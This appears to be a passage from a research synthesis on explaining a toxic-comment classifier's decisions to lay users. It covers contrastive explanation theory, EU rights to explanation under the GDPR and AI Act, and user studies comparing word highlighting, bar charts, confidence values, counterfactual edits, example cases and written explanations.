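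One is that explanations are contrastive. As *Explainable AI* (2017) puts it, a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the person expected. People often leave Q unsaid. "Why did you remove my comment?" could mean any of these:

- Why remove mine when "You are not an expert" stays up? Because mine contains "idiot".
- Why treat it as an insult rather than a denial? Because "not" lowers the score by only 0.09.
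- Why remove it rather than ask a moderator first? Because the site automatically removes anything above 0.5.

Each question needs a different answer, but the attention map is the same for all of them. *Explainable AI* also cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because only the difference between the two cases matters. This is encouraging for designers. "You are not an idiot" and "You are not an expert" differ by one word, and someone can explain why their results differ without describing any of the classifier's 144 heads.

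Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and that they choose a few causes to mention. A display of all 7,056 attention weights makes no such selection. A map of one row is selective, but the selection is based on the size of the weight, while a person would consider what the listener wants to know. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) makes a similar point with Hilton's conversational model, in which a good explanation has to be relevant to the focus of the question. The commenter already knows that the comment contains "idiot". The new information is that "not" made so little difference, yet the map shows that word in a paler shade.

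According to the same survey, probabilities alone do not explain much. People find causes more satisfying, even though probabilities matter to whether an explanation is true. "Your comment scored 0.82" is therefore a poor answer to "why", though it may help the commenter decide whether to appeal.

Miller's conclusions are about how people explain things to each other, and software that imitates these explanations may not achieve the same results. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations fit Miller's account well because they are contrastive and selective. But Xuan and colleagues' participants understood the counterfactual sentences less well than the charts, and found them harder and lacking in detail. The theory is a good guide to which questions an explanation should answer, but whether people understand the answer still needs testing.

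### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes from their personal data without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) also gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

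In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain data about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

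The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. For a credit profile like this one, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

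A company cannot refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, and it must also be intelligible to the reader. The Court did not discuss attention maps, but by its reasoning a table of 7,056 weights would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. A single shaded sentence is concise, but it would be hard to defend as a description of how the classifier reached its decision.

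This does not establish that the commenter has such a right. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Removing one comment under a news article would probably not qualify, but banning someone from an account that provides their income would be more likely to. The decision also isn't fully automated if a moderator genuinely decides each removal. Content moderation also falls under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act.

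The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including some to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to that article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the amendments are not yet law.

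The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

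Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services among its examples. A classifier that screens job applications could therefore fall under Article 86, but one that screens comments on news articles ordinarily would not.

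BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention challenging a decision, so how much detail it requires may depend on whether courts read it the way they read the GDPR.

It is also unclear how useful the right is today. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify them as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not among the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. On a literal reading, the right already applies, but the rules that determine which systems it covers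 do not apply yet. An organisation that received a request before December 2027 could object on those grounds.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that keeps an old screening system unchanged may therefore never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86, and applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

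## How people read highlighted words

A common way to explain a classifier's label to lay users is to shade the words of the text, with darker shades for higher scores. The scores may be attention weights or attributions from a method such as integrated gradients. The shading helps only if readers interpret it as the designer intended.

### The same shade on different words

Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words in randomly chosen shades of red. Participants believed that the shades showed how much each word had influenced a model that judges sentiment. They rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. Because the shades were unrelated to the words, if long words get higher ratings than short ones on average, the difference must come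 from the readers.

To separate the possible causes, they fitted a model of the form

importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve estimated from the ratings. The last two terms allow for generous raters and unusual sentences, and cut-off points turn the total into a rating from 1 to 7. The full model also has terms for pairs of factors. If people responded only to the shade, every curve except the first would be flat.

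The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly read the picture as intended. But five other things also affected the ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings.
- A word got a higher rating if it was among the darkest in its sentence, even allowing for its actual shade.
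- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter.

This could easily happen with "You are not an idiot". Head A's row for updating "idiot" gives "not" and "idiot" the same weight, 0.40, so an attention map would shade them equally. "Idiot" is longer and much more negative, so readers would probably see it as more important, even though its contribution in that row is smaller (0.89, compared with 1.26 for "not").

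Some of these effects held up better than others. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length and the gradual rise in ratings appeared in both studies that used random shades, but not in the one that used integrated gradients. In German, words in capitals also got higher ratings, which is relevant to sites where commenters often write in capitals.

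The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested, for example, whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" seems in "New York". They used Wikipedia sentences and analysed ratings from 64 people for random shades and 36 for SHAP values. With random shades, the rating of a moderately shaded word moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, and away from the shade of a neighbour that was not part of a phrase with it. With SHAP values, the phrase effect came from the word on the right and could move the rating towards or away from that word's shade. A designer therefore can't correct for neighbours with one simple rule.

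Readers also seem to treat a very pale word and an unshaded one as different in kind, although their scores differ only slightly. One participant in the first study said the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname with no visible colour. This is a particular problem for attention maps, where every weight is above zero. A moderator who sees a nearly white "not" may conclude that the classifier ignored it, when the word lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.82.

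### Bar charts and corrected shading

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with integrated gradients. One replaced the shading with a bar for each word, drawn separately from the text, with the same amount of space for every word. The other kept the shading but corrected it with a program that used the curves from the first study to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate. The program made overrated words paler and underrated words darker, repeating the process in small steps. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected shading.

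The bars removed the effect of word length entirely. The corrected shading replaced it with a different distortion that was about as bad, but kept ratings steady over time. Ratings started too high and drifted down with bars, and started too low with ordinary shading, but the difference between the two was not significant. Neither the bars nor the corrected shading removed most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, since a bar has a fixed top and bottom, but people still did.

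Corrected shading also has a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. The colours no longer match the scores, so a moderator who compares the two will find words with equal scores in different shades.

### Medical experts and attention maps

All of the distortions above can occur even when the scores are perfectly faithful. Whether people with a real task find the scores useful is a separate question. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested this using attention weights with five medical experts from different specialties, who presumably had no machine-learning training and so count as lay users.

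The experts classified abstracts of medical articles as systematic reviews, broad syntheses, randomised trials, non-randomised trials or articles to exclude. Each expert labelled 200 abstracts, 1,000 in all. They worked in Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence, with a browser extension that showed a classifier's prediction and its probability. The classifier was XLNet, an encoder similar to BERT, and its average F1 score was 0.97. Carvallo and colleagues scored each word by averaging the last layer's attention weights over the heads. The abstract appeared as plain text or with background shading, darker text for higher weights, or a horizontal bar under each word.

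After each abstract, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words had been, from 1 to 5. These are the averages that the paper reports for its main comparisons:

| Type of article | Background shading | Text brightness | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

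Even the best of these ratings is below the middle of the scale, but the predicted probability was rated above 4 on average for every type of article, however the words were displayed.

That makes sense with such an accurate classifier, because an expert who accepted its confident predictions would nearly always be right. But this result doesn't show that the probability helped with the classifier's mistakes, which were more common for broad syntheses. XLNet missed 23% of those. Carvallo and colleagues do not report whether the experts labelled more abstracts correctly with highlights than without.

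The experts also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Lower scores are better in every column except performance, their own rating of how well they had done.

| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background shading | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
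| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Background shading seemed to take the least effort, but the experts felt they did best and were least frustrated when nothing was highlighted. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts already knew the plain interface. With five people and standard deviations of 11 to 31 points, even the larger gaps could be due to chance. The many helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness, because ratings from the same person tend to be alike and one expert who hated bars could lower the average considerably.

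The study also tests only one way of turning attention into word scores. Averaging over heads can hide large differences between them, as it did with heads A and B, and the paper doesn't specify which row of the matrix the scores came from. Another method might have produced more sensible highlights, so the low ratings are stronger evidence against this particular map than against attention in general.

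The result for bars seems to contradict Schuff and colleagues' finding that bars removed a distortion, but the two studies measured different things. Schuff and colleagues measured how important a word looked, while the study of medical experts measured whether the display helped. People can read a chart more accurately and still dislike it, just as they can prefer a chart that they over-read, as Xuan and colleagues' participants did. The medical experts also read a long abstract with a bar beneath every word, while the crowdworkers read only a few words. The bars may even have made the experts more aware that the weights were on unhelpful words. Neither result shows which display a news site should use.

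### Agreement with people's own choices

Researchers can also ask people which words they would highlight and compare their choices with the model's. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, collected 15,000 sets of highlights from crowdworkers who judged Yelp reviews. They compared people with recurrent networks on which words they selected, what kinds of words these were, and how much the words' sentiment depended on context. Networks that processed the text in both directions were very similar to people on all three measures, unlike networks that processed it in only one. The similarity fell as reviews got longer.

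*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) used eye-tracking instead of asking people to mark words. In sentiment classification, the attention mechanism and human readers shared about half of their top words in one collection of texts and about 40% in another. The overlap with random weights was lower in both collections.

This kind of agreement can reassure a designer that readers won't find the highlights strange. As with ExpNet, it cannot show that the classifier relied on the highlighted words.

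Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Most people would mark both "not" and "idiot" as the words that decide whether the comment is abusive. If the map shades only "idiot", either it misrepresents the classifier or it correctly shows that the classifier is misreading the comment. An accurate map of a faulty classifier will look odd to people, so choosing explanations for their agreement with people would filter out the maps that reveal mistakes.

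### Reaction times

In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (2023), Bhan, Achache and colleagues measured whether highlighting words helps people label a text. They took attention scores from the [CLS] row of DistilBERT's last layer, averaged over the heads. No other row in that layer can affect the label. They compared these scores with LIME, SHAP and random scores. Each participant saw 100 texts with words highlighted in shades of blue, and labelled them as positive or negative film reviews or as one of two film genres.

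| Task | Measure | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Seconds | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | Correct (%) | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| First pair of genres | Seconds | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| | Correct (%) | 80.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| Second pair of genres | Seconds | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | Correct (%) | 85.9 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

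People answered significantly faster with attention highlights than with random ones on the first and third tasks, by 0.7 and 1.4 seconds respectively. Their speed did not differ significantly on the second task. Bhan and colleagues conclude that attention does about as well as LIME and SHAP and takes almost no computation.

Nobody in the experiment saw text without highlights. Random highlights may slow people down by drawing their eyes to useless words, so attention-based highlights could do better than random ones without being any better than no highlights. All participants worked at a data science consultancy, so they were hardly lay users. The paper reports 100 participants in one place and 200 in another.

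The choice of texts matters even more. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a highlight that supported the classifier's label always supported the right answer. If the classifier mislabelled "You are not an idiot", the same kind of highlight would push a moderator towards the wrong answer. Bhan and colleagues also found that people answered faster when the classifier was more confident, and concluded that confidence was linked to the quality of the explanation. A simpler explanation is that some texts are easy for both people and classifiers.

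### Editing a text to change its label

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new text, or change that output on purpose. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested 173 crowdworkers on both tasks, using classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. People classify only about 60% of these reviews correctly, compared with 90% for the BERT classifier, so participants had few firm ideas about which words should matter.

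Participants first guessed whether the classifier would label a review as fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its label, without altering what the reviewer said about the hotel. They could see the new score after each edit. In the practice rounds, most groups also saw highlights that updated as they typed. Participants got a test review without highlights after every two practice reviews. Highlights can give away the label, so a person could guess correctly with them without having learned anything about the classifier.

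Two of the groups working with BERT saw highlights from a much simpler model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Arora and colleagues had trained this "student" model to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One of the two groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most toward each label.

| Shown in practice | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Labels changed in practice (%) | Labels changed in test (%) |
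|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Student's word weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing labels. Integrated gradients helped them change labels while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test, and LIME didn't help at all. Participants did pay attention to the highlights, since with both methods about half or more of their first edits were to the darkest-shaded 20% of words.

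The word list made the clearest difference, and people still used it when the highlights were gone. The student's weights alone may have helped in the test, but the adjusted gain of 7.3 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.8 to 15.4. The list's effect was probably clearer because it states the general pattern, while highlights on one review show only what mattered there and leave the reader to work out the pattern from 20 examples.

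From a similar list for the removed comment, the commenter might learn that "idiot" raises the score of almost any comment. This would help someone who wants to post again more than a shaded sentence would, but it would also help someone trying to get real abuse past the filter. But a model with one fixed weight per word can't represent negation. It would give "not" the same effect in "You are not an idiot" as in "You are not welcome here", so the list wouldn't show the weakness that makes the removal a mistake.

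### Judging offensive sentences

Moderation differs from spotting fake reviews because people already have views on what is abusive. In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) asked 114 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each of 20 sentences was misogynistic or racist. Participants rated each sentence without an explanation, then again with word scores from integrated gradients. One group saw shaded words, green if they supported the label and red if they counted against it. Another saw a list of the words with the highest total scores in the training data, and the third saw both.

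The explanations had no significant effect on the ratings. The estimated change was −0.22 for shaded words (p = 0.72) and −0.02 for each of the other two displays (p = 0.98). Differences between sentences and between people accounted for the variation in ratings. One participant wrote that the scores had mostly "confirmed my thoughts".

This fits the idea that a moderator doesn't need help to see that a comment is abusive. It is weaker evidence that highlights never influence anyone. Participants saw the highlights just after giving an answer, and people tend to stick to what they have said. The researchers chose groups of 38 to detect a large effect (0.84 standard deviations) and could easily have missed a smaller one. The standard error of the first estimate is 0.63, so the data are compatible with a shift of about one point on the model's scale in either direction. Many of the sentences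 were also blatant, and a test with borderline comments, or with negated insults that the classifier gets wrong, might give a different result.

A few participants used the highlights to criticise the classifier. One called them "strangely unfocused", and another pointed out that they had missed a racist phrase. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues see this as the more promising use, with highlights prompting users to report what the model has misunderstood. Their view seems reasonable, but it is based on a handful of comments, and nobody checked whether the reports would have improved the model.

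### Wrong predictions and helpful-looking highlights

Most of these experiments either left out the model's mistakes or didn't analyse them separately. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, deliberately made half the predictions wrong. Their task was question answering, where a model picks the answer out of a passage, so the results may not carry over directly to classification. The 136 participants each judged whether eight answers were correct. Some saw highlights from integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, while others saw highlights made by people, but the researchers told participants that everything came from an AI.

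Participants found the human highlights significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, but they did not make better decisions with them. They judged 72% of answers correctly with human highlights, 81% with integrated gradients and 79% with no highlights. These differences were not significant, though with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study was too small to detect modest differences.

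Over the whole experiment, including groups that saw explanations in words, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Those who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26), and so did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). These correlations are a good reason to measure decisions directly instead of relying on helpfulness ratings. They don't show that helpful-looking explanations cause mistakes, because when half the answers are wrong, people inclined to trust the AI will do badly whatever explanation they see.

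Pafla and colleagues suspect that people judge highlights by whether they would have picked the same words, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. A moderator with this bias would trust a highlight on "idiot" because it is the obvious word, whether or not the classifier had used it.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 lay users to compare highlighted words with explanations written by a language model, for reviews that a system had labelled fake or genuine. On average, participants preferred the written explanations. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to 2 (written explanations much better), the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, and one asked for a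 short note beside each highlight explaining why it was relevant.

These preferences are strong, but the study measured nothing else. Answers about satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so participants were probably expressing one overall opinion. The researchers also didn't test whether the written explanations were faithful. They told the language model to classify the review itself and then justify its choice with cues that people use, such as a promotional tone, so its reasons need not match those of the classifier behind the highlights. Naveed and colleagues also point out that fake and genuine reviews use much the same words. This puts highlights at a disadvantage, since signs of a fake review are harder to highlight than insults are.

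### The studies compared

| Study | Participants | Source of word scores | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues | 50, 25 and 60 lay people | Random; integrated gradients | Perceived importance | Word length and other features distort it |
| Jacovi and colleagues | 64 and 36 lay people | Random; SHAP | Perceived importance | Neighbouring words distort it |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 5 medical experts | XLNet attention | Perceived help, workload | Low ratings, lowest for bars |
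| Sen and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Recurrent networks' attention | Agreement with people's choices | High for some networks |
| Bhan and colleagues | 100 or 200 consultancy staff | DistilBERT attention, LIME, SHAP | Speed and accuracy of labelling | Attention faster than random on two of three tasks |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 crowdworkers | LIME, integrated gradients, simple student model | Predicting and changing labels | Only the student's word list clearly helped in the test |
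| Freitas dos Santos and colleagues | 114 lay people | Integrated gradients | Change in own judgement | No significant effect |
| Pafla and colleagues | 136 lay people | People, integrated gradients, relevance propagation | Judging answers, perceived help | Human highlights preferred, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Naveed and colleagues | 166 lay people | Relevance propagation | Preference | Written explanations preferred |

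Only Carvallo and colleagues showed a transformer's attention weights to people who were probably lay users, and they had five participants. The larger lay studies used other scores to highlight words. Their findings about perception should apply to attention maps, because a reader sees only the shades and cannot tell which method produced them. Their findings about behaviour are less certain to apply. Attention maps might do worse than integrated gradients, since they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the classifier's score, but none of these experiments compared the two with lay users.

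None of the studies measured successful appeals either. The editing task comes closest, but changing a classifier's output takes different skills than persuading a moderator that the output was wrong.

### Embedding plots

None of these studies showed participants a plot of embeddings, so they provide no evidence on whether lay users can interpret one. The closest evidence is from Jeon and colleagues, who found that researchers often misread the gaps between clusters. Lay users would have the same difficulty. They would also struggle to connect one dot among 2,000 others with the comment it represents, because the dot, unlike a shaded sentence, doesn't show the comment's words.

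Researchers could test this the way Xuan and colleagues tested their charts. Participants would see the plot with "You are not an idiot" in the abusive cluster and judge two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first statement would be that the classifier represents this comment much as it represents "You are an idiot". Participants could infer this from the plot if the researchers had checked the distance between the full vectors. The second would be that the word "idiot" put the comment in that cluster, which participants could not infer from the plot.

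## Explanations in other forms for lay users

Highlighted words and embedding plots leave the reader to work out what they imply about a decision. Other forms of explanation state some of those implications directly. The table shows five examples that the person who wrote "You are not an idiot" might receive. Their wording and figures are invented.

| Form | Example | What it needs | How it can mislead |
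|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "About 60% of comments with this score are abusive" | The score, and checked labels for many comments | The average may be wrong for this kind of comment |
| Counterfactual edit | "With 'expert' instead of 'idiot', it would have stayed up" | Permission to run the classifier repeatedly | Readers may apply it to other comments |
| Similar past cases | "Moderators restored these three comments" | A measure of similarity, and past decisions | The cases may look alike for reasons the classifier ignores |
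| Summary of general behaviour | "The filter often removes comments that deny an insult" | Tests on many comments | It may not apply to this comment |
| Written explanation | "The filter reacted to 'idiot' and gave little importance to 'not'" | A person or language model to write it, and something to base it on | It can sound right without being faithful |

### Stated confidence

The simplest addition to a label is the probability that it is right. The medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study found this far more helpful than highlighted words. But a classifier's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the comments with scores near 0.8 are abusive.

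Suppose moderators check 500 comments that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 and find that 300 are abusive. For a comment that scored 0.82, the site should then state a confidence of 60%, not 82%. Suppose also that 40 of the 500 comments deny an insult, and only 4 of those are abusive. The 60% figure is right on average across the 500 comments but far too high for those that deny an insult, where it should be 10%.

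Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) compared confidence values with highlighting in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*. Classifiers had assigned films to genres from their plot summaries, and 200 crowdworkers judged whether the two or three genres selected for each film were all correct. They used four versions of the screen: the summary alone, the summary with a calibrated confidence value for each genre, the summary with highlighted sentences, and the summary with both.

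To choose the shades, the researchers ran each genre's classifier on every sentence separately. A sentence with probability P got a shade of max(0, P − 0.5)/0.5, rounded to one of five levels. A probability of 0.8 gave 0.6, and anything below 0.5 gave no shade, so the highlights never showed evidence against a genre.

Confidence values and highlighting both improved people's judgements, and highlighting helped them more in rejecting wrong genres. With this help, participants did better than both the classifiers and people who saw only the summary. A low confidence value can lead someone to look closely, but a highlighted sentence gives them something to compare with their own idea of a horror film.

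This is a better result for highlighting than most of those in the previous section. One likely reason is that people understand a whole sentence more easily than scattered words. The classifiers also made many mistakes, which gave participants plenty to catch. However, these classifiers were simple models that give each word a fixed weight, so a sentence's own score is a fair guide to its effect on the whole text. With a transformer, a sentence's effect in context may differ from its own score. Highlighting whole sentences would also be useless for a five-word comment.

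### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different label, preferably with as small a change as possible. For a site that removes comments scoring above 0.5, the task is to find an edited comment x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.5

where x is the original comment, d counts the changed words and f is the classifier's score. Software can search for such edits by substituting words and rerunning the classifier. It needs only the scores, so the method works even when an outside company runs the model. Suppose a search gives these results:

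| Edited comment | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| You are not an expert | 0.05 | Stays up |
| You are not an author | 0.04 | Stays up |
| You are really not an idiot | 0.80 | Removed |
| You are not a fool | 0.71 | Removed |
| You are a clever person | 0.03 | Stays up |

"You are not an expert" is good evidence of what caused the removal, but it is poor advice because it isn't what the commenter meant. "You are a clever person" is closer to the intended meaning, but it changes too many words to isolate the cause. A designer has to decide whether the edit should explain the decision or help the commenter write something the site will publish. The comment with "really" is also useful to a commenter, who might otherwise try to fix the problem by stressing the denial.

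Readers can infer too much from a correct counterfactual, as most participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment did. Someone who learns that replacing "idiot" with "expert" would have changed the result may conclude that the site bans the word "idiot", although a comment about Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot* might score only 0.08.

### Similar past cases

An example-based explanation shows similar texts whose correct labels are known. If moderators have restored three other comments that denied an insult, the commenter could cite them in an appeal.

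The similarity measure determines what the examples show. The comments with the closest [CLS] embeddings might be "You are an idiot" and "What an idiot". These would puzzle the commenter, but a developer could see from them that the classifier treats the denial much like a plain insult. A person asked to find similar comments would probably choose other denials, which would be more useful for an appeal but would show nothing about how the classifier represents the comment. A site that displays examples should therefore explain how it chose them. It would also need to consider whether it may show people's removed comments to strangers.

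Reading examples takes effort. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Linder and colleagues, in which people used examples and scores for a fact-checking system's inputs to learn to predict its output. More detailed explanations helped people understand the system but took more time and attention.

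### Summaries of general behaviour

All the forms above can serve as local explanations, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, and a cohort explanation covers one group of inputs. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for explaining text classifiers, using automatic measures and a user study. Participants found global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical. On the automatic measures, explanations based on word scores matched the classifier better than explanations based on rules.

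Greater trust is not necessarily good here, because a global explanation is the same for every comment and gives no sign that a particular removal is a mistake. Global explanations are also more practical for some tasks than for others. The word list in Arora and colleagues' editing experiment suited people who had to apply what they had learned to new texts, but the commenter wants to know about one decision.

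A cohort explanation may suit the moderator better. Suppose the engineers write 200 comments that negate an insult and the classifier removes 141 of them. A note with that figure gives the moderator a reason to review such removals first. The engineers can produce it without access to the model's internals, but somebody must first think of negated insults as a category.

### Teaching tools

Some interactive tools teach people how transformers work in general. Transformer Explainer, a free website, runs a small version of GPT-2 in the browser. The user types text, follows it through the embeddings, queries, keys, values and attention maps, and sees the model's probabilities for the next token. A slider changes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks that token.

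A moderator could use the site to learn what an attention weight is before looking at any attention maps. But the moderator can't use it to justify removing a comment, because it shows a different model, GPT-2, which wasn't trained on the news site's labels. Connecting the same display to the moderation classifier still wouldn't tell the commenter why the news site removed the comment, because it would show every step of the calculation without showing which steps affected the score.

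### Explanations written by people

Schmitt and colleagues tested written explanations with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists, who judged how truthful eight news items were. The researchers simulated an AI system's rating of each item rather than using a real classifier, and deliberately made two of the ratings wrong. Everyone saw the ratings. One group also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and another saw a short written explanation. Participants judged each item before and after seeing the system's output.

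The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the system's own 75%. The journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. These figures combine all three versions of the system. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both groups saw highlights, but not when both saw written explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought lay people close to the level of experts.

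The evidence that AI support helped lay people is stronger than the evidence that the written explanations helped them. Only 10 journalists saw the written version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and the crowdworkers. Comparing crowdworkers who see written explanations with crowdworkers who see only the rating would be a better test.

Crowdworkers also followed the system's wrong ratings more often than journalists did, although both groups followed wrong ratings less often than correct ones. Highlights and written explanations both increased the crowdworkers' trust in the system. Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers.

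People wrote these explanations, partly from fact-checking websites. No model was involved, so the explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful to one, and participants learned about the news items rather than about a model. This may be why the journalists, who were already good at the task, gained so little. A moderator who already understands "You are not an idiot" would probably gain little from a similar text.

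### Turning word scores into text

A site that removes thousands of comments can't have a person explain each removal, but a language model could write the explanations. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing attribution methods, passes the scores for each word to a language model with instructions only to put them into words. The prompt doesn't include the question of why the classifier chose the label, because the language model might invent a reason. One example is a film review that a classifier got wrong, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", in which a strong word means something different in context, as in the removed comment.

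People like having a written explanation with a chart. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay participants found charts of SHAP values easier to understand with one, and easier still when the text was tailored to the context. Experts gained little from the tailoring.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, including a biography with highlighted words, with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such graphics gained the most.

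The experiment didn't test whether participants understood anything better. Many of them also weren't typical lay users, since 59% reported using explanation tools at least weekly. Trust may also have increased because the researchers had told the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a picture of a faulty circuit board, the model added that such pictures had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which gives even someone who can't interpret the picture a reason to trust the system.

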